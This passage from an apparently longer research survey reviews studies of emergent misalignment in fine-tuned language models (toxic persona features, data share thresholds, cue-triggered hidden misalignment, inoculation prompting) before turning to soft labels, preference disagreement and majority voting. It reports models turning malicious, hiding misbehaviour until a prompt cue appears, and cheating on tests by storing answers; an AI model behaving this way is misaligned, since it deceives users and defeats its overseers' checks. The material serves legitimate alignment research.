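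Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened or weakened these features by steering, the method Li and colleagues used on toxicity, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

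The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the terms "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" appeared in some models' written reasoning.

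### A bad character or a habit of being wrong?

A simpler explanation is that the model learns a general habit of giving wrong answers. If someone asks whether it is safe to go scuba diving without training, a wrong answer is also a dangerous one. More than a third of the prompts in the OpenAI test concern health or dangerous activities, so this habit could account for some of the measured misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also note that Betley's misaligned models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so those models did become somewhat less accurate in general.

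But the habit can't explain everything. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature, the model recommended more illegal acts without making more factual errors. Strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Being malicious and being wrong are therefore at least partly separate inside the model.

Some answers that are neither wrong nor harmful also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and books, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while one trained on popular tastes did not. These answers contain no error to generalise from, but a model could plausibly associate such tastes with a contrarian or unpleasant speaker.

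In an even closer comparison, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment in the usual tests. The answers were identical, so the difference must come from what the request implies about the person who would write them.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made a similar comparison with false facts. They chose 12 news events where the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and for each they generated two sets of answers asserting the same false outcome. For one set, they instructed the model to state the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. Models trained on either set stated the false fact, but the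 first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

They suggest that misalignment comes from stating something the model still represents as false, which would amount to imitating a liar. To test this, they used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Among models trained on the first set, the more a model still favoured the truth on this measure, the more misaligned it tended to be. The correlation was 0.96, with one clear outlier, a fact about Pluto.

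The evidence for this last step is weaker than the correlation suggests. The two sets also differ in wording, and the coherent stories caused less misalignment even when the probe readings were similar. Still, if the model had learned only a habit of being wrong, there would be no reason to expect two sets that assert the same falsehood to have different effects.

### How much wrong data it takes

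Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but in the coding data it appeared only once 75% of the code was insecure.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment, training GPT-4o on answers about finance, law, health and programming. The table shows their results for finance and law. The second column shows the number of dangerous answers to about 100 finance questions after training on obvious errors. The other columns show the share of harmful answers to questions outside the training subject.

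| Wrong answers in the data | Dangerous finance answers | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 51 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 72 | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

Insecure code produced no harmful answers to unrelated questions at any share.

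Ouyang and colleagues conclude that performance and safety drop dramatically when only 10% of the data is wrong. The safety claim doesn't match their results. The performance claim is based on the share of answers that their judge rated "excellent", which fell from 89% to 16% in finance, from 92% to 42% in health and from 78% to 9% in law. Nearly all the other answers were still rated "good".

Errors probably did not cause most of this drop. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on correct answers alone, so the comparison is with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. If errors were responsible, more of them should have caused a larger drop, but in finance the share of excellent answers was 16% with 10% errors, 14% with 25% and 17% with 50%. A more likely cause is fine-tuning itself, perhaps on shorter or plainer answers than GPT-4o would normally write.

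The threshold for broad misalignment differs between the two studies. It is at or below 25% for health advice in the OpenAI study, but between 50% and 90% for finance and law in the study by Ouyang and colleagues. The results for health can't be compared directly because Ouyang and colleagues' table of harmful answers for health repeats the one for finance. The studies also tested their models differently. Ouyang and colleagues used temperature 0, so a model that would give a harmful answer one time in five when sampled could appear perfectly safe.

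Neither figure is a safe limit. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, although the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found that the right prompt can bring out misalignment well below the usual thresholds. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested GPT-4o with and without an instruction to write its answer as a Python string.

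When 20% of the training data was insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the questions included the Python instruction. Even at 90% insecure code, the rate for plain questions stayed below 0.4%. In a related experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When the bad examples share a recognisable feature, the model can apparently learn one character for those and another for everything else.

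Misalignment can also persist under certain prompts after further training has nearly removed it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues gave a model trained on insecure code 35 more training steps, each with four examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5%. But the models that Dubiński and colleagues tested still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, even after training on as many as 10,000 ordinary conversations. That was about ten times the rate without the instruction.

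### Which examples matter, and what happens without them

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether every wrong answer contributes equally. They used three of the OpenAI datasets (car, career and education advice) and mostly trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the direction of parameter change that would make misaligned answers more likely. Then they removed some examples and trained new models on the rest, with 12 runs for each version.

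When the model was trained on all the bad career advice, about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. So deleting bad advice can make a model worse if the remaining examples are more influential.

Even the low-ranked examples caused some misalignment. A random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced roughly the same misalignment as the full set. With a chosen 5%, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on the choice, compared with less than 5% for OLMo 3 before this training. Some of the variation between selections arose because the model learned to give bad advice less consistently when it saw only low-ranked examples.

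It is hard to predict which examples will have the most influence. The most influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those traits, or with a filter that rates text for harmfulness, worked less well than using the influence scores. Rankings of the car advice examples were moderately similar across models, but for career and education advice, some pairs of models produced rankings that were nearly unrelated or even opposite. A developer therefore can't compile one list of dangerous examples and apply it to every model.

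Correcting bad answers works better than deleting them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary conversation. He either deleted a random selection of the bad answers or had another model correct them. The middle column below is calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Change to the bad answers | Bad advice left in the data | Misaligned answers |
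| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

The model trained with a quarter of the bad answers corrected was less misaligned than the one with half deleted, even though its data had a higher share of bad advice, so the share of errors is a poor predictor here. Misalignment seems to depend on whether the model also sees correct answers on the same subject. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added as many correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them showed no clear benefit.

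This weakens the case for cleaning data by deletion, at least in fine-tuning. Deletion takes less work than correction because nobody has to supply the right answer, but Epifano's result suggests that supplying it is worth the extra work.

### Honest mistakes

All of these datasets contain wrong answers that someone, usually a language model, wrote on purpose. The mistakes in ordinary training data come from people who were trying to be right and whose other answers are mostly correct. If models become misaligned by inferring what type of speaker wrote the data, these mistakes should do much less harm.

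Imagine two speakers, a careless expert who is wrong 20% of the time and a saboteur who is wrong 90% of the time. Ten wrong answers in a row are $(0.9/0.2)^{10}$, or about 3.4 million, times as likely to come from the saboteur. But if two answers in ten are wrong, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^2\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^8 \approx \frac{1}{830{,}000}$$

so the careless expert is overwhelmingly more likely. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but it shows why correct answers could protect a model so well. The content of the mistakes matters too. A careless doctor might get a dose wrong but would not tell patients to avoid doctors altogether, so a few answers of that kind could point to a saboteur even among many correct ones.

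The best direct evidence comes from an appendix to the OpenAI study. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human errors, including about 5,000 naturally occurring wrong or low-quality answers to maths questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software. Some of these models initially looked both misaligned and incoherent, and the two problems appeared together even in models trained on good human answers. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

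This suggests that honest mistakes don't produce the effect even when they make up the whole dataset. However, models in some runs became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, so those that passed the check may have learned little from the data. The mildly wrong maths solutions of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues resemble honest slips and led to only 4% misaligned answers, which also suggests that honest mistakes don't produce the effect.

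A better test would compare real human mistakes with deliberate errors of the same size on the same questions, mixed with correct answers in the same proportions. It should include prompts that resemble the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues showed that plain questions can fail to reveal the problem. For now, the evidence suggests that scattered human mistakes are mainly a risk to accuracy, and that developers should worry more about batches of answers that are confidently and systematically bad.

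### Inoculation prompting

If bad answers cause trouble through what they imply about the speaker, a developer could keep the answers and change what they imply. *Inoculation prompting* does this by including an instruction to produce the bad behaviour in the training examples, then leaving it out when people use the model. Two teams introduced the technique in October 2025.

A model fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters normally picks up both habits. When Tan and colleagues put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, cheating on tests and unpopular tastes. All three models were much less misaligned than models trained without that sentence, though they still learned the narrow behaviour, such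 as writing insecure code.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. A similar one that mentioned writing code, but not writing it badly, gave no protection. Fine-tuning changes a model most when it trains on answers the model was unlikely to give. Tan and colleagues think the right instruction works because it makes the bad answers more likely, leaving less for training to change.

The second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), published under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned models on programs that pass one visible test by storing its answer and fail on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the models cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. The technique also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The instructions that most strongly produced the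 bad behaviour before training usually protected best against it afterwards. Adding these instructions to clean data did not significantly harm the skills tested.

Wichers and colleagues also list several limits of inoculation. A developer has to know what is wrong with the data to describe it, so the technique can't protect against unnoticed errors. Small changes in wording can greatly alter its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

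Inoculation can also hide misalignment until a cue in the prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary answers mixed with a small set that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when prompts used the same format as the biographical answers. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction. The rate was close to 100% when the instruction was restored, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many replies.

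The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own answers or on examples that include reasoning. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of prompts that repeated the inoculation instruction if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. Including reasoning in the examples cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. This may help explain Anthropic's better results. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, and the company has begun to use it to train its Claude models.

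Attempts to confine the bad behaviour more narrowly have partly succeeded. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties the behaviour to an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction, but synonyms of the word, or a prompt that negates it, often trigger the behaviour too. The method in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduces this problem, though the model still misbehaves when a prompt explicitly asks it to.

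## Does training on annotator disagreement improve robustness?

Supporters of soft labels expect a model trained on the spread of annotators' answers to do better than one trained only on the majority answer. Plank and others have argued that much of this disagreement is genuine rather than error, but that doesn't show that training on it makes a model more robust.

Studies of soft labels often report gains in accuracy, calibration and robustness together, but a model can improve on one without improving on the others. Only better accuracy with corrupted labels or unfamiliar inputs counts as robustness.

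### The loss for a divided vote

The soft-label loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$ and $q_k$ is that answer's share of the votes on an item. A developer could instead enter each vote as a separate training example. If $n$ annotators label the item, $n_k$ of them choose answer $k$ and annotator $j$ chooses $y_j$, the average loss over their votes is

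$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\ln p_{y_j} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\ln p_k$$

which is the same. So if every item has the same number of votes, the two methods have the same average loss over the whole dataset. If some items have more votes than others, entering the votes separately gives those items more weight.

If seven of ten annotators choose A and three choose B, the soft-label loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The majority label records only A, so its loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1, and training on it keeps pushing the model towards certainty even after it has reached 0.7.

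Both models would answer A, so the soft label directly affects calibration, and any effect on accuracy has to be indirect. For example, a network might learn from a vote split between "cat" and "dog" that the two look alike, which could help it classify other pictures.

### Fifty votes per photograph

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues reported the founding experiment in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). To build a dataset called CIFAR-10H, they asked 2,571 crowd workers to classify the 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's test set and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per picture. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about some of them.

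They trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of these pictures at a time, using either the vote shares or CIFAR-10's original single labels. Then they tested the networks on increasingly unfamiliar pictures, starting with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's usual training set, which these networks had not seen. The least familiar set, ImageNet-Far, contained related animals and objects, such as gazelles in place of deer and zebras in place of horses.

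Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. Accuracy improved for every network on every test set. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the gain was larger on less familiar pictures. This is true in percentage points, but errors fell by a smaller proportion on ImageNet-Far (about 4%) than on CIFAR-10 (about 6%).

Training on soft labels had a much bigger effect on confidence. It reduced the networks' loss on the correct labels by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. It also made the networks far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

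Peterson and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture's pixels to raise the network's loss. Their networks had first trained on the 50,000 standard training pictures and then on CIFAR-10H, with either soft or single labels. Under a simple one-step attack, average accuracy was about 25% with soft labels and 21% with single labels. Five of the eight networks did better with soft labels, two did worse and one was unchanged. Under a stronger attack that repeats the step many times, accuracy fell to 1% with soft labels and 0% with single labels. The loss of the soft-label networks rose more slowly, which the researchers count as greater robustness. But a network that gets 99% of pictures wrong is not robust in any useful sense, even if it is less confident in its wrong answers.

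### Is it the disagreement or the softness?

Soft labels might help only because they discourage overconfidence, which would make collecting votes unnecessary. Peterson and colleagues compared several alternatives, again on networks already trained on the standard training set. *Mixup* blends pairs of pictures and their labels, so it produces soft labels without votes. Class averages give every picture in a class the same soft label, such as the average vote for all cats.

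The table shows the average loss over the eight networks, and lower is better. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of newer pictures collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Labels used in the further training | Loss against annotators' votes | Loss on CIFAR-10, original labels | Loss on CIFAR-10.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original single labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Average votes for each class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
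| Vote shares for each picture | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| One vote per picture, drawn afresh on each pass | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Training on the votes for individual pictures clearly helps a network predict how people will divide over a new picture. On CIFAR-10.1, however, class averages achieved most of the improvement, and mixup achieved more than half of it. Much of the benefit on new pictures therefore came from softer labels and from information about which classes people tend to confuse. Training on single votes drawn at random worked at least as well as training on vote shares, as their equal average losses would suggest.

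The paper reports no accuracy figures for this second experiment, only that human labels did not reduce accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gains of one and two points would also appear in networks trained on the full dataset.

### Three more datasets

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. They trained small classifiers on top of frozen pretrained models and repeated each comparison with ten random seeds.

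They measured the distance between a model's probabilities and the vote shares by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

For the 7-to-3 vote, it is 0 if the model gives A a probability of 0.7, and 0.32 if the model gives A 0.95.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | KL, majority label | KL, soft label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
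| ChaosNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard (1,103 pictures, many of them ambiguous) | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' labels on all three datasets, but improved accuracy on only one. KL divergence fell by about 20% on average across the three. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%, but that is the figure for images alone.

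They also report "improved robustness", meaning that soft-label models could train for longer before they began to overfit and do worse on held-out data. They did not test the models on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, or corrupt any labels, so their results are evidence about calibration and, on one dataset, accuracy.

### Label smoothing

*Label smoothing* softens labels without extra annotation. It takes a fixed share of the probability from the recorded answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. With three answers and a smoothing strength of 0.3, the recorded answer always gets 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each, whether the annotators were unanimous or evenly split. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared five smoothing strengths with soft labels from ChaosNLI's 100 annotators. The model was an 86-million-parameter version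 of the language model DeBERTa, already trained on the task with other datasets.

The table shows three of the five strengths. "Tracks disagreement" is the correlation, across test items, between the model's uncertainty and the annotators'. Calibration error compares the model's confidence with how often it matches the majority.

| Training target | Accuracy | Calibration error | KL divergence | Tracks disagreement |
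| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Smoothing, 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.49 |
| Smoothing, 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.45 |
| Soft label | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the votes on average, and at the best strength it achieved more than half of the soft labels' improvement in KL divergence. But only training on the real votes helped the model identify which items divide people, because smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every item. The result held when Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20.

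The small difference in accuracy between soft and majority labels was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues had found a gain of 3.5 points on the same dataset, but with a much weaker classifier. Soft labels may improve accuracy mainly when a model has a lot left to learn about the task.

The majority label had the lowest calibration error because that error is measured against the majority answer. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 on many items where annotators voted 7 to 3 for A, its probabilities match the votes exactly. But its top answer matches the majority every time, so it scores as 30 points underconfident. Whether soft labels improve or harm calibration therefore depends on whether the model should predict the majority's answer or the division of opinion.

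### How many annotators are enough

Most datasets have three to five annotators per item, while ChaosNLI has 100. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the ChaosNLI votes and measured how much of the improvement from all 100 annotators each subset achieved.

| Annotators per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in tracking disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
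| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 annotators are enough to match the votes closely on average, but it takes 20 to 50 to learn which items are contested. With only a few votes, a contested item can look clear. If people in general split 70 to 30 on a question, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, while ten will all agree only 3% of the time.

On DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe, using three annotators per item gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in tracking disagreement. Kohli expects the exact numbers to vary between tasks. The experiment kept the set of items fixed, so it can't show whether a developer with a limited budget should buy more votes per item or label more items. It also measured only how well models match annotators, so robustness may require more or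 fewer than 10 or 20 votes.

### Adjusting a finished model

A model already trained on majority labels may not need retraining. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's output scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by 2, for example, lowers a 95% probability on a two-way question to 81%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

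Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much of the benefit of soft labels this kind of adjustment can recover. They used 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated for severity by five people. All five raters agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, so lower is better. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample of what people think.

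| Method | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, using majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible adjustment, using majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Adjustment with 12 parameters, using the votes | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on the votes, then the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

Correcting overconfidence produced half of the possible improvement, without any information about how annotators' votes were split. Retraining on the votes added only three percentage points beyond what adjustment could achieve, though the gain was consistent across random seeds. The 12-parameter adjustment worked almost as well with one vote per comment as with five, because it estimates its few parameters from the whole dataset.

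On two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse of chatbots, retraining added four or five points. Temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement on the irony data but only 27% on the chatbot data. On the irony data, training on the votes brought the model closer to both men's and women's judgments but did not narrow the gap in how well it fit the two groups. A model that gives each comment one set of probabilities can't represent both groups when their votes split differently.

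Temperature scaling helped much less in Kohli's experiment, where it lowered the majority-label model's KL divergence only from 0.226 to 0.212. That model was barely overconfident, so scaling had little to correct. Scaling also didn't make the model better at tracking disagreement. Bisharat and colleagues found the same weakness in their adjusted models. Training on the votes didn't fix this, since the soft-label model's uncertainty identified contested comments barely better than chance. This may be partly because they had five votes per comment where Kohli had 100, which made their measure of which comments are contested unreliable.

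Adjustment also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to choose among 28 emotion labels for Reddit comments and compared the spread of their answers with that of the annotators' votes. The best of three adjustments reduced the distance between the two by 12–14% for three of the models and about 1% for the fourth. A small model fine-tuned on the same dataset was still much closer to the annotators, although it may have seen some of the test comments in training.

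Temperature scaling, which Peterson and colleagues did not try, might have achieved some of the same reduction in loss on unfamiliar pictures. But it can't change a network's top answer, so it couldn't have produced their two-point gain in accuracy on ImageNet-Far. That gain is the best direct evidence in these studies that soft labels improve robustness. The Kohli and Bisharat studies included temperature scaling as a control but tested only on data that resembled the training data. None of the three studies corrupted the training labels to see whether soft labels make a model more resistant to errors.

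### Gains on contested comments, losses on clear ones

An average over a whole test set can hide gains on some items and losses on others. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) checked for this in *What Majority Labels Hide*, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments.

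The researchers fine-tuned two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on vote shares, and with a separate output that predicted each annotator's judgment. Neither alternative to majority labels clearly changed how well the models predicted the majority, and none of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

Soft labels moved the models closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. Bazaid and Zubiaga explain that the models' predictions had become less extreme on all comments, which helps when annotators split 2 to 1 but hurts when they agree 3 to 0. The models also remained poor at identifying contested comments. The best scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.6 for a simple method that uses only word counts.

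Bisharat and colleagues' soft-label models also did worst on unanimous comments. But with so few votes, some of the apparent loss may not be real. Many comments with a 3-to-0 vote would divide a larger group, and a model that gives such a comment a probability of 85% might predict that group's votes better than one that gives it 99%. In Kohli's data, where every item has 100 votes, soft labels improved the match even on the third of items with the least disagreement. Smoothing at a strength of 0.5 worsened the match on those items, leaving a distance more than twice as large as with soft labels, but it slightly beat soft labels on the most contested third.

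### Divided preferences

Preference data contains votes of another kind, on which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers often use these votes to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard method, called Bradley–Terry, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that a person prefers answer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

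For a 7-to-3 vote, the loss over all ten votes is lowest when the rewards differ by $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. With only the majority label, the loss keeps falling however large the difference grows.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets that had previously been released only with combined votes. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, the most common cause was differing tastes in answer length, a factor in 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2.

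Training on every vote did not reliably produce smaller reward differences for divided pairs, although it should have. Zhang and colleagues tried using a small difference to identify divided votes, and the method did slightly worse than chance on both datasets, whether the reward model had learned from majority labels or from all the votes. This is partly because rewards can be close either when everyone finds the answers equally good or when some people strongly prefer one and some the other.

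Their alternative predicts an average reward for each answer and a variance, which represents how much people differ about it. It learns from all the votes, including whether each preference was slight or strong. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at detecting pairs that divided annotators, where 0.5 is chance. It was as accurate as the standard model at predicting which answer people chose, so the modest improvement was again in representing disagreement. The study did not test robustness to unfamiliar prompts or corrupted votes.

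A better reward model would not preserve minority preferences on its own, because training that only maximises the average reward still favours the majority's answer. A developer would also have to use the variance, for example by removing divisive pairs or handling them separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but did not train a chatbot to test it.

Developers often have a language model judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on, about as often as when they agreed. The researchers then used their approach to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply with the request or refuse it. The benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time, so a chatbot would lose points on all 21 if it refused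 whenever some users would want it to.

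## Can dissent correct a majority that is wrong?

Eleven people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever answer the voters lean towards, so it improves accuracy only when the voters are usually right.

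Shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of majority voting, even when the average voter does well. Suppose three-fifths of the questions are easy and each voter gets 80% of them right, while the rest are misleading and each voter gets only 30% of them right. Each voter still averages 60%, but the majority now gets 99% of the easy questions right and 8% of the misleading ones, or 62% overall. A thousand voters would score 60%, no better than one, because the majority would be right on every easy question and wrong on every misleading one.

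On the misleading questions, about three voters in eleven still answer correctly. Identifying them requires information beyond the vote count, and methods that try to learn from dissent differ mainly in where they get that information.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models behave much like the voters in the second example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. So on about nine in ten of the questions the majority missed, some dissenting model had the right answer, though a few of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

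The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed.

A program can learn when to accept a dissenting answer if it has enough past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained one to choose among the answers of three models, using the similarity of the answers, ratings of their reasoning and each model's record. It beat a majority vote by 8.1 percentage points and the best single model by 4.6. The test sets had only 200 questions each. Kallem also describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains 817, so the results on that benchmark are doubtful.

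Sometimes a model's answers agree so closely that there is no dissent to use. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) sampled up to 64 answers per prompt from three small models, grouped them by meaning, and kept a typical answer from the largest group. This raised accuracy on maths by 10 to 29 points. On open-ended requests it added at most 0.3 points on a ten-point quality scale, because nearly all the answers to a prompt said the same thing. A version of one model without instruction tuning gave more varied answers, so they attribute the lack of variety to instruction tuning. Raising the temperature restored some variety, but the loss in quality outweighed the benefit.

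### Training two networks on their disagreements

Some older methods use disagreement to decide which examples to learn from. In 2017, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed training two networks on the same data from different random starting points. Both networks predict the label of every example in a batch, then learn only from the examples where their predictions differ.

If both networks are right 90% of the time on a two-class task, with independent mistakes, they differ on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the examples. When both reach 99%, they differ on about 2%. Late in training, when a network would normally start to memorise wrong labels, the pair therefore skips most of the wrongly labelled examples.

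Training only on disputed examples doesn't make their labels more reliable. If a fifth of all labels are random flips, about a fifth of the labels on disputed examples are wrong too. In 2019, Xingrui Yu, Bo Han and colleagues added a second filter, in which each network picks the disputed examples on which it has the lowest loss and the other network trains on them. A low loss suggests a correct label, since networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Exchanging examples makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes, and restricting training to disputed examples keeps the two networks from becoming too similar. They reported better accuracy than several earlier methods on image and text datasets with artificially corrupted labels.

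Both methods use the recorded label to resolve every disagreement between the networks, so they offer little protection against consistent errors. In the earlier example of foals labelled "deer", both networks would learn to call foals deer and, because they agreed, would skip the few foal pictures with the correct label.

### An ensemble with a built-in dissenter

*Devil's Advocate* (Jo, Lim and Zhang, 2021) uses three networks to classify text. The idea comes from research on group decisions, in which one member argues against the consensus to expose its weaknesses.

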